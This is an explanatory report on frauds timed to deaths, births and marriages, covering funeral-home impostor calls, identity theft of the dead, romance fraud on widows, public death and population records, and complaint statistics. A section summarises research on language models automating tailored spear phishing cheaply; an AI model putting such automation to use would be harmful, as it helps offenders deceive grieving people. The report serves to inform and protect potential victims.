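# How language models change the economics of fraud timed to deaths, births and marriages

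## How a death, birth or marriage creates an opening for fraud

Life-event fraud is fraud whose timing or story depends on a recent event in the target's life. Deaths, births and marriages create openings for it because families announce them, public offices record them, and each brings bills, forms and calls from strangers. Bereavement fraud targets the survivors or estate of someone who has just died. Criminals exploited these events before artificial intelligence. According to a Fox News report on funeral scams, burglars once read obituaries to learn which houses would be empty on the day of a funeral. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of the research and writing needed to tailor a deception to one person.

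A Florida case shows the older, unautomated form of this fraud. Lisa Ann Motto's husband died on July 30, 2023, and the funeral home published his obituary that day. Just after 8:30 the next morning, a man called and said he worked there. According to Motto's account in NBC Philadelphia's *‘Despicable' funeral home scam preys on grieving family members*, he wanted an urgent deposit for insurance and said she owed $5,000 but could start with $2,500 through Zelle or Apple Pay. She tried to pay, but both services flagged the transfer as suspicious. The caller had moved on to PayPal when her son overheard and told her to hang up.

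### What the caller needed

He had to learn of the death soon enough to use it. Motto believes he found her through the obituary, and the timing fits, but neither news report confirms this. The Georgia Consumer Protection Division's warning *Funeral Imposter Scam* lists what offenders take from such notices: the names of the deceased and the surviving relatives, the date and place of the funeral, and the name of the funeral home.

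He also needed a story that a grieving person might expect to hear. Families do owe funeral homes money, and few people have arranged a cremation before, so a call about an unpaid fee is plausible. Some offenders also fake their caller ID. A week after her husband died, Jennifer Lothspeich of San Diego got a call that showed the number she had saved for his mortuary. The caller's story was much less convincing than the number. He or she demanded $4,990, or at least a $50 deposit, and insisted in the middle of the night that a funeral was in progress. Lothspeich had already settled the bill and did not pay.

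The victim's state of mind can also create an opening. Motto had slept badly, and she went along with the caller even though his figures did not match the ones she had from the funeral home. After losing a husband, "your brain is kind of mushy", she told Fox News. According to *Protecting Customers During Stressful Moments*, advice to banks from the US Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement, stress reduces working memory, so people miss inconsistencies and comply more readily with requests that sound urgent or official. This is guidance rather than a study, and only surveys can settle whether recently bereaved people lose money more often than others.

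The last step is payment, and in Motto's case no money was sent. Some weeks earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud in the United States, had published a warning about funeral-home impostors. The agency advises families never to pay anyone who insists on a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or a gift card, because such payments are hard to trace and recover, and to ring the funeral home on a number they already know to be real. Some families pay without making that call. In *Criminals Pose as Funeral Home Employees to Steal from Grieving Families*, published by AARP, the American organisation for older people, a Virginia funeral director recalls a family telling him that they had sent $2,000 to his employee Craig, but he had no employee by that name.

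### The main types

The call to Motto was an impostor scam, in which the offender poses as a trusted person or organization. Other frauds that exploit the same events differ mainly in whom the offender deceives and how long the opening lasts.

| Type | Whom the offender deceives | What happens | How long the opening lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor scam on survivors | The family | A caller poses as the funeral home and demands money at once | Days to weeks |
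| Identity fraud in a dead person's name | Lenders, tax offices, health providers | Someone borrows, claims or files tax returns as the deceased | Until those institutions learn of the death |
| Romance or investment fraud on the widowed | The surviving spouse | A supposed friend or partner builds trust, then draws out money | Months or years |
| Identity fraud in a child's name | Lenders | Someone opens credit in the name of a child with no credit history | Often years |
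| Fake wedding invitation | Supposed guests | A message posing as an invitation carries a harmful link or file | The wedding season |

Identity fraud against the dead, which AARP says is called "ghosting", exploits the delay before banks and tax offices hear of the death, and depends little on grief. For that reason, Consumer Ed's *Preventing identity theft of a deceased spouse* (2015), a Georgia state advice column, tells a widow to notify the Social Security Administration and the tax authority, and to keep personal details out of the obituary. Identity Theft Resource Center's *What is identity theft of deceased individuals* points out that the thief may also be a family member, who needs no public notice to know about the death.

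In romance fraud against widowed people, the offender has no deadline to invoke and may spend months on one person to get the inheritance. The Justice Department's *Eight Individuals Charged In Fraud Scheme Targeting Widows* (2019) describes a Utah indictment over a scheme aimed mainly at widowed women over 65. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants feigned relationships with dozens of victims and took more than $6 million over about two years. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Ghanaian National Sentenced for Online Romance Fraud Scheme* reports a 40-month prison sentence for a man who defrauded a recently widowed woman he met on a dating website. AARP also describes a smaller, related fraud in which self-styled psychics charge bereaved people for supernatural comfort.

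The evidence for births and weddings is thinner. The Federal Reserve's list of predictable moments of vulnerability includes buying a home, divorce, retirement and the death of a loved one, but not births or weddings. *New parent?*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, warns that identity theft can start at birth. The opening it describes is the child's clean credit record, which nobody will look at for years, and has little to do with tired parents. In India, Free Press Journal's *Police Issue Alert On Wedding Invitation Scam Using APK Files* covers a warning from the Indore police about invitations from unknown numbers, and Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Wedding Invitation Costs Bengaluru Businessman Rs 5 Lakh* reports an alleged loss of 500,000 rupees to one of them. These frauds fit the category only loosely, because the target is a guest rather than the couple and the wedding may not exist.

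### Targets and guardians

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, helps explain why such openings matter. It holds that a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone or anything able to prevent the crime, such as a witness, a neighbour or a lock. Cohen and Felson had theft and assault in mind, but later researchers have applied the theory to fraud, as *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* does for victims aged 60 and over. In *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?*, Parti (2023) distinguished technical guardians, such as antivirus software and credit monitoring, from social ones, chiefly relatives. Parti also cited earlier casework in which people defrauded by strangers were more often childless and without family nearby than people exploited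 by their own relatives.

A death can make someone a more suitable target for fraud and take away their guardian on the same day, which few other events do. *Examining older adults' vulnerability to online health scams* describes a suitable target as valuable, visible and accessible. A new widow may have an estate or an insurance payment on the way, a published notice names her, and she answers unknown numbers because undertakers, banks and insurers really are calling. She has also lost her guardian, the person she would have talked to about an odd phone call.

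The loss of guardians isn't uniform, however, and the reported cases suggest that it may come later than one would think. Motto's son was in the house. In Alabama the funeral director Hope Chandler Etherton was arranging a dead man's hair before his wake when a caller tried the same trick on the widow. The couple's son handed Etherton the phone. The caller gave the name of Etherton's brother, Blake Chandler, and hung up when she told him who she was. A funeral gathers people, some of whom know exactly what the family owes, and they go home afterwards. If that pattern is general, impostors who strike in the first week face more guardians than a romance fraudster who appears three months later, even though the shock is greatest at the start. But a handful of news stories can't establish this, because reporters hear more readily from people who escaped and are willing to talk.

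Weddings and births fit the theory less well. A wedding doesn't remove anyone's guardian, and a newborn has devoted guardians, although they aren't monitoring the child's credit file.

Online fraud complicates the theory because offenders can reach people anywhere at any hour. Offender and target mostly don't need to share a place, so timing matters more. The study of online health scams adds another complication by separating exposure, meaning contact by a fraudster, from victimization. Cheap messages affect exposure, while grief and distraction, if they matter, affect what happens after contact.

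The theory largely leaves out the offender's effort. Cohen and Felson assumed, in Parti's summary, that motivated offenders are everywhere, and so they looked for the causes of crime in the routines of victims. But when a fraud takes time to research, write and follow up, an offender with limited hours will skip any target whose likely payment isn't worth the work, however suitable and unguarded that target may be.

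### Phishing, and what a language model adds

Most research on that work concerns phishing, the use of deceptive messages to make recipients open a link, reveal information or pay. The US standards agency NIST lists eight definitions in its glossary entry *phishing*, nearly all of them about getting information from people through emails or websites. The call to Motto was not phishing by most of those definitions, because the caller asked for money by phone. The difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because researchers who test language models on fraud mostly study emails.

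Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient with facts about that person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three degrees of tailoring. Generic messages use little or no information about the recipient, semi-personalized ones use where the person works or studies, and hyper-personalized ones use current projects, particular interests and named acquaintances. A death notice gives a fraudster almost enough for the highest degree without any research, since it names the relatives and the firm they are dealing with.

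In a survey of working adults, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found that details matching a reader's role and routines made simulated phishing emails more credible, while wrong or vague details aroused suspicion. Lothspeich's midnight funeral was a wrong detail of this kind.

Heiding and colleagues calculated the expected revenue from one message by multiplying the click rate, the conversion rate and the average sum taken. The click rate is the share of recipients who open the link, and the conversion rate is the share of those clicks that end in money for the offender. They measured the click rate on 101 volunteers. They found no credible conversion rate for fraud, so they used figures from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35% and rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries.

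If an offender sends 1,000 messages and half the recipients click, about 12 people pay at the median rate, 3 at the lowest and about 40 at the highest. Any estimate of profit therefore depends heavily on the share of clickers who pay, which nobody in the study observed. This is also the number that a bereavement seems most likely to change, because someone too exhausted to check is more likely to go through with the payment after the first contact.

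A language model can do several parts of the work. It writes fluently in whatever tone the user asks for, and it translates, so an offender no longer needs to know the target's language. With web search, it can also summarize public information about a person. Heiding and colleagues found that gathering the facts and writing one tailored email by hand took them about 34 minutes per target, while their automated system did both for roughly four cents.

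Models can also hold a conversation and remember what the other person has told them, which matters most for slow frauds that take up months of an offender's attention. The Justice Department's *Ghanaian National Charged with Running Romance Scams* describes an indictment, unsealed in December 2025, that accuses a network of using AI software to assume false identities and grow close to elderly victims.

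Other requirements stay much the same. The offender still has to learn of the event in time, which public notices made easy long before chatbots. The money still has to pass through a payment system, and it isn't clear that a more fluent script would have kept Zelle and Apple Pay from flagging Motto's transfers.

So there is a respectable argument that language models change little in this kind of fraud. The obituary already supplied the details needed to tailor the approach, and a personable man with a telephone got a widow as far as her payment app without any software. If research and writing were never most of the work, making them easier won't bring in many new victims. The counterargument concerns people whom offenders used to leave alone, either because the likely sum was too small to justify half an hour's work or because winning their trust would have taken months. The effort required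 may have protected them. Which argument is nearer the truth is an empirical question that depends on whether easier tailoring makes more people worth targeting when they are vulnerable.

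## What public records and notices reveal about life events

Fraudsters can learn of a death, birth or marriage from official registers, from families' notices, or from data brokers, which compile facts about households and sell them, mostly to advertisers. Most of the documentary evidence about what these sources reveal comes from laws and official registers, because officials must record what they release and to whom. Nobody keeps such records for obituaries or wedding pages, although a stranger may learn more from them.

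A source is useful for an impostor scam on survivors only if it appears soon after the death and helps the scammer find a survivor. Most official death records fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Source | Who publishes it | How soon | Living people it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obituary | The family or funeral home | Often within days | Spouse, children, other relatives |
| Public version of the US Death Master File | The federal government | After three calendar years | None |
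| Grant of probate in England and Wales | The probate service | Usually months after the death | The person handling the estate |
| Unclaimed estates list in England and Wales | Government lawyers | While nobody has claimed the estate | None |
| Birth announcement | The parents | Days, or earlier if they announce the pregnancy | Parents and child |
| Wedding page | The couple | Often months beforehand | The couple, sometimes their families |

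### Deaths in the United States

Families or funeral homes write obituaries to announce the funeral and record a life, and no public office checks them. According to AARP's *Obituary Scams*, obituaries commonly include the birth date, the places where the person lived and worked, and the names of relatives. Those details are enough for a fraudster to approach the family, but identity fraud in the dead person's name requires more, above all a Social Security number. AARP describes criminals buying that number separately.

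Until 2014 the federal government itself sold the Social Security numbers of people who had died. They were in the Death Master File, a list of deaths that funeral homes, hospitals and families report to the Social Security Administration. It gives each person's name, Social Security number, and dates of birth and death. The file became public through a freedom-of-information lawsuit settled in 1980. Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate, who speaks for taxpayers inside the US tax authority, told Congress in 2012 that the original aim was to prevent fraud. Pension funds needed to know when a pensioner had died so that they could stop paying. By 2012, she said, criminals were using the same data to commit tax fraud.

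A speaker in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Hearing on Social Security's Death Records* (2012) said Social Security's death file covered 84 million people, with 1.5 million added each year, and worried most about the identities of dead children. Olson explained the risk to parents, who may generally claim a child who died during the year as a dependant on that year's tax return. If a thief claims the child first, the tax authority stops the parents' return and freezes their refund, and they have to persuade officials that the child was theirs.

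A section of the budget act that Congress passed in December 2013 restricts access to the Death Master File. For three calendar years after a death, the Commerce Department may release the person's entry only to people and firms it has certified. The final rule, the National Technical Information Service's *Certification Program for Access to the Death Master File* (2016), requires applicants to show a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, or a legitimate business purpose based on a law, regulation or fiduciary duty. They must also safeguard the data, and they face penalties if they pass it to someone who doesn't qualify. The agency charges applicants $2,930, and they must renew the certification every year.

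The limit is a delay rather than a permanent ban because a stolen identity loses its value once institutions know that its owner is dead. In Vote Smart's *Introduction of the "Alexis Agin Identity Theft Protection Act of 2013"* (2013), the sponsor of a bill with the same three-year limit argues that older death data is of little use to identity thieves. The bill was named after a girl who had died of cancer just before her fifth birthday. Senator Bill Nelson said that someone had taken her identity from the file and used it to file a false tax return, according to WFDD's *Tighter Access to Death Master File Has Researchers Worried*, an NPR report. The report also gives the official forecast that the limits would save more than $700 million in fraudulent refunds over ten years.

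Genealogists, who know the public version as the Social Security Death Index, thought Congress had picked the wrong target. The Legal Genealogist's *SSDI still in the gunsights* cites testimony by J. Russell George, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. He said new filters had stopped $1.3 billion in potentially fraudulent refunds, while a new system for catching returns that used a dead taxpayer's details had stopped $1.8 million, about one seven-hundredth as much. The forecast behind the law implied savings of $70 million a year, nearly forty times that $1.8 million.

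The two figures measure different things. George reported what a new system had caught, which may have been a small part of the fraud, and his figure may have left out returns on which a living person claimed a dead child. Even so, it gives the forecast little support. The change in access offers a better test. If the file was a main source, refund fraud in the names of the recently dead should have fallen after March 2014. But the tax authority was adding filters in the same period, so even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to the change in access.

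The law also does not restrict most of the information an impostor needs. Under the final rule, a name or date of death that someone learns from an independent source is not restricted data, and the file's legal definition does not include the bare fact that a person has died. A newspaper can still print a death notice the next morning. The file also never named the widow or the funeral home. The delay protects the dead person's identity during the years when a lender might still accept it, but it does almost nothing to protect relatives from impostors who call them.

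### Probate and unclaimed estates in Britain

Probate is the legal process that confirms who may deal with a dead person's property. In the United States, state courts handle it, and access to their files varies. In England and Wales, the public can search grants of probate and the estate notices in the Gazette, the official journal. The Government Legal Department's *Unclaimed estates list* (2013), a web page that officials still update, refers families to both. Creditors and overlooked relatives can use these records to find out who is handling an estate. Strangers can too, but usually only months after the death, which is too late to send a false funeral bill but leaves time for a slower fraud on the inheritance.

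When someone in England or Wales dies without a will or known relatives, their property passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. The government published a list of these unclaimed estates so that missing heirs could come forward, but took it offline in July 2025. According to the Law Gazette, a BBC programme had alleged that information on the list helped criminals to create fake wills.

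The Government Legal Department's list of unclaimed estates is public again in a shorter form. In *Unclaimed Estates list reinstated following review* (January 2026), officials reported "no evidence" that the list had been the source of fraud, but thought it prudent to publish less. It now gives only the person's name, date of death, area of death and a reference number. The department updated the list on 5 November 2026 and has warned that it may restrict or remove access without notice if new allegations arise.

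"No evidence" is a weak finding in a case like this. Anyone could read the list without leaving a name, and a forger could have heard of the same death from a neighbour or a care home, so reviewers would have struggled to connect a false will to the list even if the connection was real. The BBC's allegation is hard to prove for the same reason, since a forged will for an estate on the list doesn't show that the forger found the estate there.

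Neil Fraser, whose heir-tracing firm worked on the BBC investigation, told the Law Gazette that trimming a spreadsheet would not fix the system. He thinks fraud happens because officials do little to verify applicants, and assets can be moved before anyone checks. His firm makes money from such estates and would benefit from a fuller list, but his argument doesn't depend on that. However, genuine relatives can often supply the details that officials removed (date and place of birth, and maiden name), so withholding them leaves officials something to check claims against. It also makes it harder for a family to recognise a relative with a common name.

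These frauds also have different victims from the call to Lisa Ann Motto. The people on the list died with no relatives that officials could find, so there is no grieving household to telephone. The losers would be heirs who never knew they had inherited, or the Crown.

### Sweden's open population data

Sweden publishes far more about the living. A person's address and identity number, which contains their date of birth, are public by default (Hannasdotter, *Så utnyttjar kriminella ditt offentliga personnummer*, 2026). Under *Lag om ändring i folkbokföringslagen (1991:481)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), the Tax Agency registers every marriage, birth and death in the country, even those of people who were never in the population register. Commercial search services republish much of the population data. One of them, MrKoll, covers about 8.4 million people in a country of fewer than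 eleven million, according to *Tillsynsskrivelse Nusvar AB*, a supervisory letter from the Swedish privacy authority, IMY.

The debate over search services is largely about older people. *Kartlagda i förväg* (Staunstrup, 2026) describes a police analysis of about 5,000 phone frauds reported in the Stockholm region between January 2025 and March 2026. The victims' average age was about 79, and three-quarters were women. The districts that stood out had many older residents, many people living alone and often high incomes. Björn Seeth, a detective inspector at the national fraud centre, said offenders often get information about potential victims from ordinary search services.

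This is better evidence than a columnist's warning, since the police went through thousands of reports and Seeth investigates fraud professionally. But a victim's report mainly records who was called, and the pattern of ages and districts would look much the same if the callers had used a stolen customer list. The connection to public records is clearer in a case Hannasdotter describes, in which a burglary gang in Gothenburg identified its victims through an official service showing who owns a car.

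The Stockholm figures are also weak evidence about life events. Many women of 79 who live alone are widows, but the police figures cover age, sex and district, not how recently anyone had lost a husband. Losses can also fall sharply while the records stay open. Staunstrup reports that the criminals' total proceeds dropped from 712 million kronor in 2023 to just under 302 million in 2025, which the police attribute partly to greater public vigilance.

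Hannasdotter notes that a caller can make a false call sound genuine by reading out the person's birth date. In Sweden, knowing the date doesn't prove that a caller is genuine, because birth dates are public.

For years Swedish law protected the search services. A publisher can obtain a certificate that gives it constitutional protection for free expression, which exempts it from the right to erasure under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Most sites will still remove an entry on request, according to *How do I remove my personal data from open online websites*, a guide from the digital-rights group DFRI, though people may have to ask again later.

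That protection narrowed in 2026. *EU-domstolen* (Eriksson, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in July that merely selling criminal judgments online is in principle not journalism. On 3 November the privacy authority reprimanded four services that had drawn some 3,800 complaints, citing new case law from the EU court and Sweden's Supreme Court. According to *IMY* (Karpmyr, 2026), MrKoll and Upplysning had failed to honour people's requests for erasure, and the other two had handled data about crimes unlawfully. The authority now holds that the Swedish exemption conflicts with EU law. A reprimand carries no fine, however, and the underlying records remain public at the agencies that hold them.

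Changing Sweden's constitution is slower. Schjødt's *Sweden's constitution under review due to privacy concerns*, a law firm's commentary, describes a November 2024 proposal to limit protection for material that improperly invades privacy. The government was concerned that large compilations of data help criminals study potential victims. Sten Bergheden, a member of parliament, argued in a motion that people should not have to appear in services that compile such data against their will. But in *Offentlighet, sekretess och integritet*, from the 2025–26 session, the parliament's Constitution Committee (Konstitutionsutskottet) recommended rejecting every motion before it on openness and privacy, partly because inquiries were still under way.

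### Births and weddings

Official birth records are often closed to the public. Many American states release a recent birth certificate only to the person it concerns, close relatives and others with a legal reason to have it, because people use the certificate to get other identity documents. In Sweden, however, the identity number makes everyone's birth date public.

Where officials withhold birth records, parents often publish much of the same information themselves. A typical announcement appears within days of the birth, gives the child's name and birth date, and identifies the parents. Its audience depends on the privacy settings of whoever shares it. Confidentiality rules for registers don't apply to a parent's own post, so closing the register may do little to hide a birth from someone looking for one.

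A birth announcement is still of little use for the fraud that officials warn new parents about, which is opening credit in a child's name. That usually depends on an identity number, which sensible parents do not post. The 2012 hearing suggests that children's numbers leaked through a government list of the dead instead. The announcement would be more useful to a stranger who wanted to deceive the parents, since it shows that the household has a new baby and perhaps unfamiliar paperwork. There is very little public evidence that offenders use birth announcements in this way.

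Marriage law has traditionally favoured public notice before the wedding, so that anyone who knows of an obstacle, such as an existing spouse, can object. Afterwards the register serves as proof of the marriage, which a widow may need decades later to claim a pension. Access rules vary by jurisdiction, but the official entry usually gives little more than names, a date and a place.

The couple's own wedding page may also give the venue, the timetable, the families' names and a gift list. It goes up months in advance, when the couple are paying deposits to firms they have never dealt with before. Strangers can therefore know the date of a wedding before many of the guests do, whereas they usually hear of a death afterwards. Fraudsters don't necessarily use this information. The Indian invitation frauds didn't require it, because the sender could invent a wedding.

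### Data brokers' lists

Instead of reading these notices, an offender could buy information about life events from a data broker. Knutsson (2026), in *Why widows and divorced women are targets for retirement scams*, a column for Fox News, says that brokers' profiles may include age, home ownership, estimated income, household make-up and signs of marital status, and that buyers can infer who has recently been widowed. Advertisers pay for such information because a household's purchases change when it gains a baby or loses an earner.

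Knutsson also claims that criminals who target widows for romance and investment fraud often start with broker profiles. He names no broker that sold such a list and no offender who bought one, and his column recommends paid services that remove people's data from broker sites. But the widow quoted in his opening example joined a dating service because somebody suggested it, and the man's pictures appeared there. Nothing in her account suggests that he had looked her up beforehand.

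The American rule on the Death Master File offers firmer evidence that companies trade in death data, though not that criminals do. While the agency was drafting the rule, commenters asked it to exempt direct marketers, life insurers and others from its audits, arguing that other laws already regulated them. The agency refused, but agreed to accept suitable audits done for other purposes. Marketers can use the file innocently, to take the dead off their mailing lists. Matched to addresses, the same information would also show which households had just lost someone. Certification and audits are partly meant to control what happens to the data after it leaves the government, but they don't cover a broker who learns of a death from an obituary.

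### The case for open records

Scientists were among those who objected when Congress restricted access to recent records in the Death Master File. Gary Chase ran Harvard's Nurses' Health Study, which had followed about 250,000 nurses for more than three decades and needed to know when they died. He told NPR that losing the data would be like reading a long novel without its last pages. Genealogists, pension funds and life insurers also relied on the file. Researchers with federal grants later pressed the certifying agency to treat them as eligible, and it agreed that they could qualify if they met the same conditions as everyone else.

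The strongest argument for keeping death records open is that it prevents fraud. Stuart Pratt, who led a trade group for consumer data companies, pointed out that identity thieves already scour obituaries and try to open accounts in the names of the recently dead. A bank that can't check the official record may not know that an applicant is using a dead person's name. This kind of fraud, called "ghosting," works only until institutions learn of the death, so hiding deaths from them would give thieves more time.

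When Britain's unclaimed estates list went offline, heirs lost an easy way to learn about an inheritance. Fraser and Fraser, a firm that profits from finding such heirs, estimated that more than 400 new estates were hidden from families who might claim them while the list was down. It is unclear how many of those estates had a living heir. The review later found no evidence of fraud.

In *Så hotas landsbygdens säkerhet när insynen minskar*, Björn Eriksson, a former national police chief, writes that Swedish citizens have been able to read official documents since 1766 in order to scrutinise power and protect their own interests. He adds that a right to court judgments means little without private databases, because few people can practically request judgments from courts across the country. His argument is weaker for home addresses and birth dates, which reveal little about how the state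 behaves. Olson made a similar distinction in the United States, quoting the Supreme Court's 1989 view that freedom of information serves the public's interest in learning "what their government is up to". She also noted that judges had since recognised privacy rights for the dead and their surviving relatives.

The United States has since moved towards giving institutions wide access to death records and everyone else delayed access. In February 2026 President Trump signed a law that gives the Treasury permanent access to the complete records, replacing temporary access that would have expired at the end of the year, according to the Ways and Means Committee's *With Rising Concerns Over Fraud, Taxpayer Protection Legislation to Halt Improper Payments* (2026). The Treasury announced on 21 July that it had kept $99 million from going to dead people. *Treasury Buries Payments to the Deceased*,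 from Citizens Against Government Waste, credits this to a new payment verification system and the expanded access to the records.

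## Reported cases and complaint statistics

Official warnings and news stories describe particular life-event frauds in some detail, but they can't show how common those frauds are. The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission collect hundreds of thousands of fraud complaints, but their published totals don't show how many followed a death, birth or wedding.

### Funeral-home impostors

In June 2023 the FTC's *Business Blog* (2023) warned of a "new scheme" in which callers pose as a funeral home and threaten to cancel the funeral unless the family immediately pays more. The agency wrote the notice for funeral businesses, hoping they would warn people in their area, and published a separate alert for families.

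An earlier version of the scheme appears in the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Obituary Scams Target Grieving Families* (2020), which warned that thieves were scanning death notices in local news outlets and calling relatives about a supposed unpaid debt. Others came to the door with a parcel that the dead husband or wife had supposedly ordered and demanded payment. The 2023 version added the threat to the funeral, which gives the family only a few days to sort out the problem.

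The National Funeral Directors Association's *Scam Alert* describes some families who hung up, called the funeral home and learned that they had paid their bill in full, and others who sent the money. Some callers demanded a "security deposit" of about $1,500 on a prearranged funeral. Motto and Lothspeich faced demands of about $5,000, and the Virginia family lost $2,000. Any of these sums could pass for the balance of a real funeral bill.

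In July 2026 the coroner of Chattooga County, Georgia, Jeremy McElhaney, warned that impostors were watching online obituaries and then demanding immediate payment from relatives. According to AM 1180 Radio's *Chattooga County Coroner Warns Families About Funeral Home Impersonation Scam*, he added that he personally knew the operators of all three funeral homes in the county and that they did not do business that way. His alert mentioned no sums or victims, and he may have been responding to calls to local families or passing on a warning from elsewhere. In December the public radio column *Consumer Handbook* (Cantoni, 2026) advised families to be careful about what they put in obituaries because "bad actors" read them too.

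Such warnings show that the scheme has lasted, but officials rarely say how many reports prompted them. A coroner may issue a warning after a single call, so repeated warnings don't show whether the fraud is growing.

### Debts and secrets of the dead

Other impostors invent something the dead person owed or hid. In Murray, Kentucky, callers posing as Veterans Affairs staff tried to convince Donna Herndon, 74, that her late husband owed the agency money, less than a month after he died. The attempt failed and was added to the state attorney general's scam alert list, according to the public radio station WKMS.

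Jeanne LaFleur of North Carolina reported her husband's death to the federal government two days after he died. The day after the funeral, a woman called to say that LaFleur had reported it too late. News-Topic's *Scammers target veteran's widow* adds that the call appeared to come from the number LaFleur had used to make the report. Anyone faking caller ID to impersonate the government would want to copy a number that widows call, so the match may not mean that her report was leaked.

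O'Connell's August 2026 article for the finance site Moneywise, *AI scammers are now mining obituaries for victims*, describes the best-known case of this type. A widow lost $7,000 to callers who said they had helped her late husband cover up tax avoidance and told her to pay to "preserve what was left of her inheritance".

A claim that a dead man cheated on his taxes is harder to check than a funeral bill, because his family can call the funeral home but can't ask him. A widow who half believes the accusation also has a reason not to mention it to her children or the police. AARP lists a call about a dead relative's taxes, unpaid bills or "unfinished business" as a warning sign, whether the caller claims to be an official, a debt collector or an insurance broker.

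### Does AI scan the obituaries?

O'Connell also writes that the fraudsters used artificial intelligence to go through obituaries and choose the widow. Her son gave the account to Truecaller, which sells caller identification and fraud prevention. The company's spokesperson, Clayton LiaBraaten, passed it to USA Today, and Moneywise got it from USA Today. The son could easily have known that his mother lost $7,000 and what the callers told her, but not how they found her, unless they said so.

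LiaBraaten's employer also benefits when people worry about unknown callers. He made a similar case a year earlier in WJXT's *FBI reports 43% surge in elder fraud* (2025), observing that older people "come from a generation that answered their phones". He may still be right, but the claim about AI needs support from someone who has seen how offenders work.

Fox News' *Criminals impersonating loved ones by phone in disturbing scam* makes the more cautious claim that scammers "scrape" obituary websites, which implies that they use software to collect pages automatically. Such software is much older than chatbots and doesn't need a language model, so even a proven case of scraping would not show that AI had chosen the victim. The claim is plausible, but it describes how scammers work in general and is not evidence about any particular offender.

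The official warnings are weaker evidence that fraudsters use language models than the headlines suggest. In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, Los Angeles prosecutors wrote of thieves scanning death notices. McElhaney spoke of "monitoring" obituaries, but a person with a web browser could do that too. A quick approach is also weak evidence, since the man who called Motto the morning after her husband's obituary appeared could have read it himself.

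Better evidence that fraudsters use language models would be a seized computer, a fraudster's chat history, or an AI company's description of an account it had closed. A sudden rise in scam calls across many small towns at once would also suggest this, because a person reading notices by hand has to choose which towns to search. None of the public warnings includes the counts needed to detect such a rise.

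### Invented deaths, real weddings and newborns

Some offenders make up a death instead of using a real obituary. In October 2026 the sheriff of Grant County, Washington, warned about Facebook posts that falsely say a mutual friend has died in an accident. The posts look like news reports, with police cars and crime-scene tape. According to KIRO 7's *Sheriff's office warns of Facebook scam using fake death notices* (2026), the links lead to a fake login page that steals passwords, or to harmful software. The criminals then use the stolen account to send the same notice to all the victim's friends.

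In California, John Fanning, 80, found that his contacts had received an email inviting them to his funeral, according to his account in *Palm Desert senior says email phishing scam faked his death, hacked contacts* (Jreij, 2026). Like the fake wedding invitations in India, this fraud fits the category of life-event fraud only loosely, because no such event has happened in the target's life.

There are few cases involving real births and weddings that include names and sums. Nothing ties the Bengaluru businessman's loss to a real couple's wedding plans. The false tax return in Alexis Agin's name drew on a list of deaths, and the District of Columbia's warning to new parents does not describe a particular family's loss.

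This short list doesn't show that such frauds are rare, because American complaint statistics would hide most of them. The FBI sorts complaints by the age of the person who files them, so when a 34-year-old mother reports a loan in her baby's name, it counts her complaint under people in their thirties. The FBI's "Crimes Against Children" label concerns sexual abuse and exploitation, not identity theft. Because children's credit files go unchecked for years, a theft committed this year may not produce a complaint until the 2040s.

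A complaint from a couple who paid a deposit to a wedding photographer who doesn't exist would fall under the FBI's "Non-Payment/Non-Delivery" category, which covers goods and services that never arrive. That category had 56,478 complaints in 2025, and the FBI doesn't say how many concerned weddings.

### What older Americans report losing

People aged 60 and over filed 147,127 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2024, with losses of $4.9 billion, according to The Washington Times (2025). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the age group's 2025 losses at $7.7 billion. The FTC keeps its own complaint database, the Consumer Sentinel Network, and reports to Congress each year on fraud against the same age group. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the FTC's most recent totals.

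| Americans aged 60 and over | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | 147,127 | 201,266 |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $4.9 billion | $7.7 billion |
| People who told the FBI they lost over $100,000 | About 7,500 | 12,444 |
| Complaints to the FBI that mention AI | Not recorded | 3,143 |
| Losses reported to the FTC | $2.4 billion | $3 billion |
| FTC estimate of actual losses | $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion | $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion |

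Adding the two agencies' totals together could count some losses twice. The FTC's database takes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

News reports have also misreported some of the FBI's figures. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* says older people's losses rose by 37%, but complaints rose by 37% and losses by 59%. The Washington Times gives an average loss of $83,000 for 2024. Dividing the $4.9 billion lost by all 147,127 complaints gives about $33,000, so the higher average must cover a smaller group, perhaps only people who lost money. The average across all complaints for 2025 is $38,500.

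Investment fraud accounts for nearly three-fifths of the total increase. Older people's reported losses to it rose from $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion in a year. Widows with an inheritance may be among those investors, but the FBI's tables don't include marital status.

Some of the rise may also come from changes in how people fill in the form. Giving an age is optional, and more than a fifth of complainants in 2025 did not give one. Between 2024 and 2025, phishing complaints from people who gave their age as 60 or over doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064, but the total from all ages barely changed, from about 193,000, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), to 191,561. Phishers may have shifted towards older people, or more older people may have stated their age. The published counts fit either explanation.

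### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of that, which was less than 5% of their total reported losses.

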